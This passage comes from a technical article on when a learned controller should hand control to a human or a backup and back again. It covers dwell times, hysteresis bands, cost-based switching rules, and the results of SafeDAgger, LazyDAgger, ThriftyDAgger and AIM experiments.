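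The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, which became the dwell time. The backup takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region from which recovery is assured, reduced by a 5-centimetre margin for the distance the robot can cover in one control period. The learned controller resumes only if the robot is inside that region and 12.45 seconds have passed.

On a square track with sharp corners the results were as follows.

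| Controller | Largest deviation | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained controller | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained controller with backup | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Controller with training cut short | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Controller with training cut short, with backup | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

The backup kept both learned controllers within the 1-metre limit. But the fully trained controller with its backup was hardly faster than the backup alone, and it strayed further from the path. The dwell time of 12.45 seconds probably explains much of this. The robot covers about 6 metres in that time at half a metre per second, and the straight stretches between corners are only 7.5 or 10 metres long. A robot that needs the backup at every corner therefore has little straight track left for the faster controller. On a gently curved track, where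 the backup was hardly needed, the fully trained controller lost almost no speed.

The deviation of 0.936 metres also exceeded the 0.681 metres that Jäger and colleagues had expected from simulations of the backup, because the random paths in those simulations had not included such sharp corners. They suggest using an average dwell time to shorten the wait, although this would require stricter monitoring.

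### Counting good seconds instead of all seconds

A fixed dwell time ends after a set period, regardless of the risk. An off-delay, like the one Kondaveeti tested on alarms, allows the return to the learned controller only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds in a row. This rule is easy to express in a behaviour tree, a common way of organizing a robot's controllers. The tree runs the learned controller if the condition for returning is met and the backup otherwise.

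One bad reading makes the condition false, so this single rule gives both an immediate switch to the backup and a delayed return. In the formal definition that Sprague and Ögren use, a tree selects its controller from the current state alone, so the designer has to make the timer part of the state.

The weakness of this rule is its sensitivity to false alarms. If harmless spikes in the score occur less than T seconds apart, the learned controller never regains control. A fixed dwell time would let it return between spikes.

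### A person in the backup's place

When a learned controller defers to a pilot, the pilot takes the place of the backup controller. The theorems require the backup to be ready at the instant of the switch and to behave as its model predicts, but a person cannot be relied on for either.

Readiness alone changes the numbers a great deal, because the look-ahead in SOTER would have to cover the time a person needs to take over. If that took five seconds, the hypothetical drone would have to alert its pilot 25 metres from the nearest wall instead of 1.5 metres. A drone in a city street is nearly always within 25 metres of something, so the pilot would fly nearly all the time.

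The dwell time grows too. Suppose that a pilot needs r seconds to get ready and that V grows at a rate g meanwhile. After that, V shrinks at the rate λ as before. The pilot's spell must then last longer than

r + (ln μ + g·r)/λ.

With μ = 4, λ = 0.5, and invented values of r = 3 seconds and g = 0.2 per second, this comes to 7.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

People also react with a delay once they are in control. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* extends the dwell-time condition to delayed controllers by replacing λ with λ − βd, where d is the delay and β is the system's sensitivity to it. In the paper's simulated example, where β is 2.5, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the required dwell time from 1.30 to 2.2 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2 seconds. Beyond 0.24 seconds, no dwell time satisfies the condition, and even an alert person takes roughly a quarter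 of a second to react to something they see. Failing the condition does not prove that such a system would be unstable, and an aircraft would have other constants.

### The Delft driver model

Kaustubh, Willemsen and Mazo (2016) model the driver mathematically in *The modeling of transfer of steering between automated vehicle and human driver*. In their simulation, a car changes lanes at constant speed, and steering passes between a lane-keeping system and the model driver. The driver looks 15 metres ahead, compares the car's course with the desired one, and turns the wheel, with a delay in the arm muscles' response.

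The team calculated from the equations for both that the average time between switches must be at least 5.13 seconds. The driver's effort at the wheel and the car's sideways acceleration kept oscillating when steering changed hands every second, but the oscillations died away when the intervals were 5, 15 and 10 seconds.

No real driver took part, and a timer rather than a deferral score triggered the switches. The two test cases also lie far apart on either side of 5.13 seconds, so they confirm the direction of the effect but provide little support for that exact value. The value also applies to one particular driver, whose gain (how strongly the driver responds to an error) is 1.

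Other drivers in the same model behave differently. The highest gain that kept the driver within 0.3 metres of the intended course was 2 at 90 km/h but only 1.2 at 120 km/h. At 100 km/h, a driver with a gain of 2, which the paper calls stressed, oscillated severely if the switch came ten seconds or more into the lane change. So when the handover happens during the lane change matters, as well as the time since the last handover. The model also leaves out the time a passenger needs to look up or find the wheel, because its driver steers by the same equations from the first instant.

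*The design and analysis of steering interactions* (Kaustubh, 2014), the thesis behind the paper, shows how requiring a minimum average time between switches can shift work onto the driver. It limits each spell of automated steering to 1.5 seconds, so for the average to reach 5.13 seconds, each of the driver's spells must last at least 2 × 5.13 − 1.5 = 8.76 seconds.

### When the person is failing

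All these calculations need figures for how a particular person controls a particular machine. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, point out that computing a dwell time normally requires full knowledge of the system's dynamics. They propose an algorithm that estimates dwell times from data while the system runs. It assumes that each mode has linear, unchanging dynamics, and it chooses the control law for each mode. But a pilot's responses change with fatigue, and an algorithm cannot set them. The method also gathers its data over many switches, and a person should not have to go through many handovers so that an algorithm can learn how to space them.

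A slow pilot needs a longer dwell time, but no dwell time is long enough for a pilot who is losing control of the aircraft. V is then growing (λ is negative), so a longer dwell time makes the deviation larger. If V grows at a rate of 0.5 per second, a dwell time of seven seconds multiplies V by 33 and the deviation by nearly six. The learned controller might by then be able to fly the aircraft well, but the dwell time prevents it from taking over sooner.

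An exception for emergencies needs a measure of the aircraft's safety while the pilot is in control, such as its distance from the edge of the safe region. The deferral score doesn't provide this. It estimates the risk under the learned controller, so neither a low nor a high score is evidence of how well the pilot is coping. The exception also needs a controller that can be trusted to take over.

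Jäger and colleagues suggest that a robot could have several verified backups for different situations. With a pilot in the loop, one of these backups could be allowed to take over from the learned controller or the pilot at any moment, and the dwell time would restrict only the return to the learned controller. The proof of safety would then depend on that backup instead of the pilot. A backup that can only stop the vehicle may be enough for a delivery robot, but an airliner's backup must be able to keep the aircraft flying.

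## Theory: the best switching rule when each handover has a cost

The bands and dwell times so far came from the noise in a score or the stability of the machine, and didn't account for the cost of a handover to the pilot. If a designer can quantify that cost, ordinary optimization produces a complete switching policy, which includes a hysteresis band even though the designer didn't specify one.

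The usual tool is a *Markov decision process*, which describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state, such as a certain height, speed and wind strength. Someone chooses an action, the action has a cost, and chance determines the next state. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything that matters about the past has to be part of the state. Working backwards from the last step gives the policy with the lowest expected total cost. At the last step, the best action is the one with the lowest cost. One step earlier, it is the one with the lowest sum of its own cost and the expected cost of what follows, and so on back to the start.

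*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2020) is a later version of the paper that supplied the switching cost in the first section. It divides each step into two layers. In the first, the switching policy chooses which agent acts. In the second, that agent chooses the action in its own way, which the switching policy cannot alter. The costs are the same three as before, for the action, the agent and any switch. The state has to include the previous agent because the switching cost depends on who had control one step earlier.

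### Why a band follows

A hysteresis band follows from this model in a few lines of algebra. Let J_M(s) be the expected cost from now to the end if the machine acts in state s and all later switches are the best possible. Let J_H(s) be the same with the human acting now. Leave any charge for switching at this step out of both, and define

Δ(s) = J_M(s) − J_H(s).

When Δ is positive, the human is the better choice for this step. Switching to the human has cost c_H, and switching back to the machine has cost c_M.

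If the machine had control last, keeping it there costs J_M and handing over costs J_H + c_H. Handing over is cheaper when

Δ(s) > c_H.

If the human had control last, the choice is between J_H and J_M + c_M, so returning control is cheaper when

−Δ(s) > c_M.

Between the thresholds −c_M and c_H, whoever has control keeps it. The width of this band, c_H + c_M, is the total cost of handing control over and back. If handovers have no cost, both thresholds move to zero and a single threshold is the correct rule.

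Raising the per-step cost of human control raises J_H and lowers Δ, so the human gets control less often. Unlike a higher handover cost, it leaves the distance between the two thresholds unchanged. A designer who tries to stop chatter this way will only move it to riskier states.

Some invented numbers show how the rule treats short disturbances. Handing the aircraft to the pilot costs 3 units and handing it back costs 1. In a gust, the controller's expected cost is 0.5 higher per step than the pilot's, and in calm air it is 0.5 lower. The wind is the same whoever flies, and long calm spells separate the gusts. With k steps of a gust still to come,

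Δ = 0.5k − 1.

The 1 accounts for the pilot having to give the aircraft back when the gust ends. With four steps left, Δ is 1.0, and the controller keeps the aircraft even though the pilot would fly each of those steps better. With nine steps left, Δ is 3.5, and handing over is worthwhile because the pilot saves 4.5 units over the gust, while the two handovers have a total cost of 4. Once the pilot has control in a long stretch of gusts, the same calculation applies in reverse, and a lull has to last more than eight steps before it is worth giving the aircraft back.

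This assumes that the system can predict when a gust will end. If it has only the probability q that each step is the last, a handover is worthwhile when the average gust, 1/q steps, is longer than eight steps. Whether a handover is worthwhile is then the same at every step of the gust, so the pilot should take over at once or not at all. Waiting to see whether the gust persists, as a persistence timer does, makes sense only if a gust that has already lasted a while is likely to continue for longer than one that has just begun, or if the first reading may be an error.

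### From costs to a score

The thresholds c_H and −c_M apply to Δ, which has units of cost, whereas a deferral score is usually a risk or an uncertainty. To set thresholds on the score, the designer has to know how Δ changes with it. Suppose that on the invented approach

Δ = 40 × (score − 0.525).

Then switching costs of 3 and 1 give thresholds of exactly 0.60 and 0.50, the band used earlier. If the stakes double, so that 80 replaces 40, the thresholds become about 0.56 and 0.51. The band should be narrower where mistakes are more serious, because the switching costs are smaller relative to the harm. A designer worried about chatter close to the ground might well widen the band there instead.

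The algebra also assumes that Δ is known exactly. A system that can only estimate Δ will still chatter if the errors are large compared with the band. A band width based only on handover costs can therefore be too small for a noisy score, so it still needs to be checked against the waiting times calculated earlier for noise.

### Learning when to switch

Calculating Δ requires knowing what the human does in each state and how the system responds. Balazadeh and colleagues propose UCRL2-MC, an algorithm that learns both while the team is working. It counts how often each agent chose each action in each state, and where each action led. From these counts it works out a range of plausible values for each probability, which narrows as data accumulate. Before each episode it computes the policy that would have the lowest cost if the true probabilities lay at the favourable end of every range. An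 agent with little experience in a state therefore looks good there until its results show otherwise, so the algorithm tries it.

*Regret* is the extra cost compared with the best policy of someone who knew all the probabilities from the start. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. If a run is a hundred times longer, the limit on total regret is about ten times higher, so the limit on average regret per step falls to about a tenth. This guarantee is about the long run, and the early handovers are experiments on a real person, in states where nobody yet knows how well that person will do.

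The test used a simulated three-lane road. In each episode the car advanced ten rows, and at each row the driver steered left, right or straight ahead. The penalty was 0 for landing on clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. The machine had trained on roads without other cars. The "human" was a formula that estimated the penalty for each of the three cells ahead, with random errors, and steered toward the cell with the lowest estimate. The simulated human generally did better than the machine in heavy traffic and worse in light traffic. Each switch added a penalty of 0.1, each step of human control added 0.2, and each step of machine control added nothing.

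After a few thousand episodes, the policy let the machine drive in light traffic and switched to the human as traffic grew heavier. When the team set both charges to zero, the policy switched to the human more often in heavy traffic. The theory predicts this change, but because both charges changed together, the comparison can't separate the effect of the switching charge from that of the extra charge for human control. The charges were also small. Using the human for a single step added 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of hitting a car by four percentage points.

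Over 20,000 episodes the algorithm's regret grew more and more slowly, while the regret of either driver alone rose in a straight line. With one team, the algorithm did about as well as UCRL2, the general-purpose method it builds on. It did better than UCRL2 with ten simulated drivers of differing accuracy. How a car moves along the road doesn't depend on who is driving, so the algorithm can pool that part of the data across teams and learn only each driver's behaviour separately.

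The method needs a finite list of states. The simulated road has about 1,900, but an aircraft's speed and position vary continuously, so the designer would have to divide them into cells. The simulated human also drives equally well no matter how recently it took over. Balazadeh and colleagues point out that their proofs still hold if an agent's behaviour depends on who acted at the previous step, but this would cover only the first step after a handover, which is a tenth of a second on the invented approach. For a pilot who takes three seconds to settle in, the state would have to include the number of steps since the handover, up to thirty, and the algorithm would need data on the pilot at each of those steps.

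### Committing to a stretch of the task

An episode-level handover replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Its formal counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from the rewards or penalties of their actions, is called an *option*. An option consists of the states in which it may begin, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a condition for ending it. In "the pilot flies from the first gust warning until touchdown", the option begins at the warning, the policy is the pilot's flying, and the ending condition is touchdown.

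Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this framework would fit mathematically, but they decide against using it because options normally represent skills or sub-tasks that a designer can train. A human driver is not a sub-task, and nobody can optimize the driver's policy.

If ending an option carries no penalty, a program may as well choose again at every step, and the options then serve no purpose. A *deliberation cost* prevents this by imposing a penalty each time an option ends and the program has to choose again. With a penalty of η, it is best to continue the present option unless the best alternative is better by more than η. When the only options are the pilot and the controller, this is the rule derived above with c_H and c_M both equal to η, and the band is 2η wide.

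Within the model, a commitment can never beat the best step-by-step policy, provided that policy can observe the condition that ends the commitment. The policy can then match the commitment by not switching until the condition is met, or switch earlier when that lowers the total cost. Suppose the pilot has committed to flying the aircraft until touchdown, and a lull of twelve steps arrives. Handing those steps to the controller would save 6 units and the round trip would cost 4, so the commitment loses a net saving of 2.

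But twelve steps is only 1.2 seconds, too short a rest to be useful to a pilot, so the invented charge of 4 is too low for a person. If the charge for a round trip were 150 units, equal to 30 seconds of the pilot's extra effort in calm air, the step-by-step policy would ignore every lull shorter than 30 seconds. During a descent of a few minutes, it would then behave much like an episode-level handover. The remaining reasons for an explicit commitment lie outside the model. A commitment holds even when the estimate of Δ is badly wrong, which can help or hurt, and it lets the pilot plan the rest of the descent knowing who will be flying.

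### Deferring before the trouble starts

Even when the penalty for a handover is small, the handover can come too late. Joshi and colleagues built an artificial task to test for this, with eight states and fifteen steps. State 6 has a reward of −5 and every other state has a reward of +1. The machine makes its mistakes earlier, in states 2, 3 and 4, where it picks actions that make state 6 more likely. The reward in those states is still +1, so immediate reward alone gives no reason to defer to the human there.

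Their method, which compares deferring now with deferring one step later, learned to defer in states 2, 3 and 4. A version that considered only the next reward instead deferred in state 6, after the damage had occurred. The following table gives the results after tuning each method. It also includes results for a simulated diabetes treatment. Higher values are better and exclude the cost of deferral.

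| Method | Artificial task: value | Steps deferred | Diabetes: value | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at long-term outcome | 8.03 | 51% | 36.9 | 40% |
| Looks at next reward only | 5.58 | 100% | 36.8 | 41% |
| Defers permanently | 3.04 | 51% | 13.3 | 0% |
| Machine alone | −1.80 | – | 13.2 | – |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | – | 34.2 | – |

On the artificial task, the short-sighted version's best option was to defer to the expert at every step, so it matched the expert's performance. The version that looked ahead did better than either agent alone, with half as much help from the expert. In the diabetes simulation, the two versions performed almost equally because a treatment's effect shows up soon, and looking ahead helps more when mistakes take longer to appear.

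The row for permanent deferral is only weak evidence against latches and other long commitments. That method also had no information about what the expert would do, so it couldn't estimate how a permanent handover would turn out. In the diabetes simulation, it never deferred.

The share of steps deferred does not determine the number of handovers. If 51% of the steps in a fifteen-step episode are deferred, they could be one run of about eight consecutive steps or about eight isolated steps, and Joshi and colleagues' penalty for deferral is the same in both cases.

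In their work, "early" means before the patient's condition worsens, and the expert acts at full strength from the first step. A pilot needs time to prepare, which is a second reason to defer early, and we can add this to the gust example. Suppose the pilot needs three seconds, or thirty steps. Before that, the pilot performs 0.5 units per step worse than the controller in a gust, and after it, 0.5 better. Suppose also that a forecast gives some chance that a ten-second gust will begin in three seconds.

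If the pilot takes over when the gust begins, the first thirty steps lose 15 units, the other seventy gain 35, and handing control over and back loses 4. This saves a net 16 units if the gust comes and loses nothing if it does not. If the pilot takes over three seconds early, the thirty calm steps lose 15 units and the two handovers lose 4, but the pilot is then ready for the whole gust, which gains 50. This saves a net 31 units if the gust comes and loses 19 if it does not. The early handover is better on average when the chance of a gust is above 56%.

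When the chance of a gust is 60%, the pilot should therefore take over early, although four times in ten there will be no gust. A designer can reduce the number of unnecessary handovers by separating the warning from the handover, so that the pilot prepares for three seconds while the controller keeps flying. A false alarm then takes some of the pilot's attention but does not transfer control.

### Which models charge for a switch

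Some recent work on repeated deferral has no use for a switching cost, and for good reason. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, study a forecaster that can pay for an expert's prediction in each round. The cost of a round is the squared error of the forecast plus the expert's fee, and the system applies the one-shot deferral rule afresh each time. (The "switching" in the title refers to changes in the conditions that generate the data.)

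In forecasting electricity demand, consulting an expert affects what the system learns but not the demand itself, whereas in flying an aircraft, the choice of who has control affects what the aircraft does next. Choosing the source with the lowest cost in each round is therefore sensible for forecasting, and on three real datasets the system had the lowest average cost of the nine methods compared. The system's performance guarantee is relative to an ideal chooser that can switch sources every round without penalty. This is a demanding standard for forecasts but would be a poor one for handovers, because the ideal chooser could itself chatter.

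*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) does include a cost for handovers and lets the human take part in the decision. Its model is a game in which the human and the machine both try to minimize the same total cost. It is based on models of attackers and defenders who compete for control of a computer system. While the machine has control, the human can try to take over alone and succeeds with probability p, but the handover is certain if the machine also requests it. While the human has control, the machine gets it only if both agree. Each attempt or request costs h when the human makes it and a when the machine does, even if control does not change hands.

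The best strategies again have separate thresholds for the two directions. The human gives up control when the expected future cost of human control exceeds that of machine control by h + a, because both players have to act. The human can take control back alone, which is worthwhile when the human's advantage in expected future cost is at least h/p. With the values from the paper's numerical example, h = 0.35, a = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.50, in units of the squared deviation from the target, and the band is 1.05 wide. If the human's advantage exceeds about 0.67, it is worthwhile for the machine to act too, which makes the takeover certain.

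In that example the simulated human removes 9% of the deviation at each step and the machine 6%, but using the human has a higher cost. With p = 0.55 and thirty steps to go, the solution gives control to the human near the start and returns it to the machine towards the end. *Flip-Team* (2026) studies the same kind of cooperative game, in which the human can override the machine.

Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that p cannot be measured directly and may change with the situation. They suggest that it reflects a mismatch between the human's and the machine's goals, and they offer a second version of the game in which p is 1 and each player has its own costs. The designer then no longer has to estimate p, but must find out what a handover costs the particular human, in the same units as a deviation from the flight path.

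## Robot-learning experiments: one threshold against two

In theory, a lower threshold for returning control reduces handovers but gives the human more work. Researchers have tested something close to this on robots that learn by copying a supervisor, who takes over when the robot seems likely to go wrong.

A robot trained only on recorded demonstrations drifts into situations the demonstrations did not cover, where it has nothing to copy. In DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, the robot acts, an expert gives the right action for every state the robot reaches, and these answers are added to the training data. Answering at every step exhausts a human expert, so later methods such as SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger (2016 to 2021) bring the expert in only at selected moments. These methods are old by the standards of robot learning, but their experiments compare rules for handing control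 over and back on the same tasks.

### SafeDAgger's single threshold

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car from camera images, with 30 decisions a second. The expert was a rule-based program that knew the exact positions of the road and the other cars. A second network, the safety policy, predicted from the same images whether the driving network was about to disagree with the expert. A state counted as unsafe when

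(network's steering angle − expert's steering angle)² > τ,

on a scale from −1 (full lock one way) to +1 (full lock the other). With τ = 0.0025, a difference of more than 0.05 was unsafe, which applied to about a fifth of the initial training examples.

The safety policy estimates the probability that a state is unsafe, and this estimate is a deferral score. The expert drives when the score is above one half, and the network drives when it is below. The rule does not depend on who was driving a thirtieth of a second earlier, so it is the same single-threshold rule as in the invented approach.

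After training on demonstrations alone, the network drove poorly by itself, but with the safety policy it completed the test laps perfectly. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic, and these shares fell as training went on. Zhang and Cho measured queries to the expert and the expert's share of driving time but not handovers, so the 7.1% could consist of a few long spells or many single steps.

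### LazyDAgger's return test

Hoque and colleagues counted the handovers and found that SafeDAgger switched often, partly because the safety policy returned control to the robot too early. LazyDAgger keeps the same test for calling the supervisor but changes the test for returning control in two ways.

While the supervisor is in control, the system has access to the supervisor's action and can compute what the robot would have done in the same state, so it can measure the gap between the two instead of predicting it. The threshold for returning control can also be stricter. If β_H is the gap that makes a state unsafe, control returns to the robot only when the measured gap is below β_R, with β_R < β_H. The team calls the range between the two thresholds a hysteresis band, which is slightly loose, since β_H applies to a predicted gap and β_R to a measured one.

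LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions during training, so that the robot sees recoveries from a wider range of situations.

The first tests used three simulated walking robots, with a trained program as the supervisor. LazyDAgger made 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah, 56% fewer on Walker2D and 46% fewer on Ant, averaged over three training runs each. The robots learned at least as well with LazyDAgger. On HalfCheetah, it also reduced the supervisor's total burden, however little each switch added. On the other two, the supervisor acted for more steps under LazyDAgger, so the total burden was lower only if a switch counted for more than 4.3 steps of acting on Walker2D or 7.6 steps on Ant.

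The second set of tests used real cloth and a human supervisor. A robot arm had to smooth a crumpled square of fabric, line it up in the camera's view and fold it into a triangle in at most fifteen actions. Each action was a grasp and a pull, which the supervisor could specify by clicking and dragging on an image. The robot had learned from 20 demonstrations and did no further learning during the trials. Each method had ten trials.

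| | Robot alone | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 10 trials | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches, both directions | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | – | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

The supervisor acted nine more times with LazyDAgger but went through 32 fewer switches. If a switch takes as long as L human actions, the two burdens are equal when

53L + 34 = 21L + 43, so 32L = 9 and L = 0.28.

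LazyDAgger therefore burdens the human less when a switch takes more than about a quarter of the time needed for one grasp and pull, as almost any real interruption does.

The length of the supervisor's spells in control probably explains the difference in success. The supervisor averaged 1.3 actions per spell with SafeDAgger and 4.1 with LazyDAgger. Lining up the cloth takes several precise actions in a row, but SafeDAgger's rule gave control back after about one, and five of its trials ran out of actions.

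SafeDAgger made 53 switches in 142 actions, and LazyDAgger made 21 in 90. The total fell by 60%, but the rate per action fell by only a little over a third, because successful trials ended sooner with LazyDAgger. The supervisor of a cloth-folding robot cares about the total. The rate is a better guide for an aircraft's approach, which doesn't end early because control is going well.

The sample is also small, at ten trials per rule, but two equally good rules would produce a difference in success this large only about 2% of the time.

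### How much of this was the band?

In the physical cloth trials the two thresholds were equal, so there was no band between them. They were also equal in a simulated cloth-smoothing test, where LazyDAgger again switched less than SafeDAgger. No noise was added in the physical trials, and both rules used the same test for calling the supervisor. The whole difference between 53 switches and 21 therefore came from the new test for giving control back.

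The published algorithm suggests how LazyDAgger can lengthen the supervisor's spells even when its two thresholds are equal. When the measured gap is small enough, LazyDAgger returns the robot to its normal mode. But if the safety policy predicts a large gap at the next step, the supervisor stays in control. The robot therefore acts again only after passing two tests, one on the measured gap and one on the predicted gap. Under SafeDAgger, a single mistaken prediction of safety is enough to end the supervisor's spell.

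The walking machines did have a band, with β_R a tenth of β_H on HalfCheetah and Walker2D and half of it on Ant. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Hoque and colleagues removed two in turn. One version went back to using the safety policy to decide when to return control to the robot, and the other left out the noise. The full method learned better than both, except on Walker2D, where the version that used the safety policy did about as well.

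No version removed only the band. The closest test was a set of runs that varied both thresholds. Performance and burden were less sensitive to β_R than to β_H, and a lower β_R tended to raise both. The case for measuring the gap before returning control is fairly good, but these experiments provide little direct support for the second threshold itself.

The gap can be a misleading measure for an aircraft. In a lull between two gusts, the pilot and the controller may both hold the controls still, so the gap is zero even if the controller would handle the next gust badly. The gap can also stay large when the controller flies well, because two good pilots may correct the same error differently. Such a controller might never match the pilot closely enough to regain control.

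### Novelty, risk and a budget

The same group also objected that LazyDAgger decides when to call the supervisor by the size of the predicted gap between the robot's action and the supervisor's. A small disagreement during a grasp can ruin the task, even though a large one is harmless when the gripper is moving through empty space. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaced the predicted gap with two other scores.

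*Novelty* measures how unfamiliar a state is. Five networks train on different samples of the demonstrations, and where their proposed actions vary widely, the demonstrations probably gave little guidance. *Risk* is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. It is meant to detect familiar but delicate situations. In the main test, a simulated robot had to put a ring over a peg, and risk was high when the ring was wedged against the peg's side.

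The supervisor takes over if either score is above its threshold. Control returns to the robot only when the measured gap between the supervisor's action and the robot's is small and the risk is below a second, lower threshold.

Setting these thresholds by hand would be laborious, so the supervisor sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the system may call for help. With a budget of 1%, each takeover threshold is the level that only 1% of the states visited so far have exceeded. The return threshold for risk is the median risk score of all the states visited so far. The two risk thresholds therefore form a true hysteresis band on one score, and the band is wide. Since novelty and risk each get the full budget, together they can exceed it. In the ring test, novelty triggered a takeover in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, nearly twice the budget in total.

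A budget like this controls how often the robot calls for help but doesn't ensure that the calls match the need. A good robot may be safe even in the worst 1% of its states, and a bad robot may need help in half of its states.

### Ten people and three robots

Hoque and colleagues tested the effect on supervisors by asking ten people to look after three simulated robots, all putting rings over pegs, while playing a card-matching game. When a robot needed help, a chime sounded and the participant left the game to steer the robot from a keyboard. Each method ran for 350 time steps. In a fourth condition, participants had no card game and watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in. The averages were as follows.

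| | Person decides | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

(An intervention is one spell of human control, so it normally involves two handovers.)

LazyDAgger needed fewer than half as many interventions as SafeDAgger, but the participants steered for almost as long in total because each intervention lasted twice as long. The robots took about 700 actions by themselves under each method. Even so, 5.1 tasks were completed with LazyDAgger, compared with 3.0 with SafeDAgger. This agrees with the cloth trials, where help was more useful in long blocks.

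ThriftyDAgger had only a fifth fewer interventions than LazyDAgger but completed 80% more tasks. Fewer handovers can hardly explain such a large gain, so calling for help at better moments probably mattered more.

The timing data suggest that switching between two windows on the same screen took surprisingly little time. Subtracting the time spent steering from the total leaves 165 seconds for cards with SafeDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 260 with ThriftyDAgger, or 6.4, 6.5 and 7.6 pairs a minute. LazyDAgger halved the interruptions compared with SafeDAgger, but people played cards at about the same rate and still spent 1.9 seconds steering per action. These are rough figures from ten people whose results varied a good deal.

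The interruptions still bothered participants, who reported more frustration and mental effort with SafeDAgger than with LazyDAgger or ThriftyDAgger. Some felt that the robots kept requesting help in much the same situations, which resembles the noise-free cycle described earlier.

### Fewer calls, more failures

The results for LazyDAgger are less favourable in a second experiment on the same task. The team first used each method to train a separate robot for 10,000 steps with help from a person. They then tested each robot alone in 100 runs and with human help in 20 more. "ThriftyDAgger without risk" calls for help based on novelty alone, and "without novelty" calls for help based on risk alone.

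| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Interventions in 20 runs | Human actions per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 17 of 20 | 81 | 4.9 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 11 of 20 | 30 | 9.7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 20 of 20 | 27 | 15.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 7.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49% | 12 of 20 | 12 | 13.1 |
| Person decides | 57% | 20 of 20 | 23 | 14.9 |

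The robot trained with LazyDAgger performed better on its own than the one trained with SafeDAgger, but it gained little from human help during the final test. Help raised its success rate only from 48% to 55%, while SafeDAgger's rose from 24% to 85%.

Too few interventions cannot be the whole explanation. ThriftyDAgger without risk is a close match for LazyDAgger, because its robot was about as good alone and it called for help equally often, 30 times in 20 runs. It even used less human time, yet it succeeded in 18 runs instead of 11. LazyDAgger seems to have called at the wrong moments and missed some of the right ones. In the cloth trials, too, both of its failures happened because the robot did not call for help when it was badly wrong. (SafeDAgger had three such failures there.)

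One likely cause is the threshold for calling the supervisor. In the ring test, SafeDAgger called for help at a predicted gap of 0.008, while LazyDAgger's threshold was 0.015, nearly twice as high. LazyDAgger's return threshold was a quarter of that, about 0.004, so its two thresholds lay on either side of SafeDAgger's single one. As the alarm formulas showed, raising the calling threshold delays the first handover, but lowering the return threshold doesn't. A fairer test would have kept the calling threshold at 0.008 and lowered only the return threshold. That might have kept most of the reduction in switching without the missed calls, but we can't tell from these data.

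This sample is also small. If LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger were equally good with human help, a difference as large as 17 against 11 would occur about 8% of the time.

Results from a block-stacking task in the same simulator support the idea that the number of calls is a poor measure by itself. These figures come from the training runs, in which a person was always available.

| Method | Interventions | Success with help |
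|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 574 | 27 of 68 |
| LazyDAgger | 85 | 36 of 75 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 153 | 111 of 120 |
| Person decides | 201 | 124 of 125 |

SafeDAgger interrupted the person most and had the lowest success rate. LazyDAgger interrupted least, so a designer who counted only handovers would have picked it, but it failed more than half the time. ThriftyDAgger and the person who chose freely when to intervene both used more interventions than LazyDAgger, and nearly all of their runs succeeded.

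### Predicting when a person would step in

Much of the more recent work has focused on the deferral score. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that novelty is a poor guide to when a person would want control. They recorded a simulated car's uncertainty, measured as disagreement among several networks, and compared it with the moments when a supervisor stepped in. The uncertainty stayed below the threshold when another car suddenly swerved in front, but was above it on a bend that the network had already mastered.

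The AIM method trains a network to predict interventions directly. The training target is +1 where the robot's action differs from the supervisor's by more than a limit ε, and −1 for the supervisor's own actions. The network also learns to raise its score in states that tend to lead to such disagreements, so that the robot can request help early. The supervisor takes over when the score is in the top 5% of those seen so far, and the robot resumes when the measured gap between their actions is at most ε. The request and return tests are therefore based on the same limit, the first through prediction and the second through measurement, much as in LazyDAgger's cloth trials.

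After about 2,000 steps of supervision each, a car trained with AIM completed 82% of its test drives alone and one trained with ThriftyDAgger completed 58%. The supervisor completed 84%. In a simple maze of four rooms, AIM reached 63% with about 400 steps of supervision, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000.

These results measure how well the robots learned. The main comparison counts the supervisor's steps, not the handovers. On the road, the supervisor took a slightly larger share of all steps with AIM (24%) than with ThriftyDAgger (21%). The supervisor was another trained network, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test with people. AIM may well chatter less, because it calls for help near obstacles instead of all along the road, but these figures can't show whether it does.

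### Separate tests for each direction

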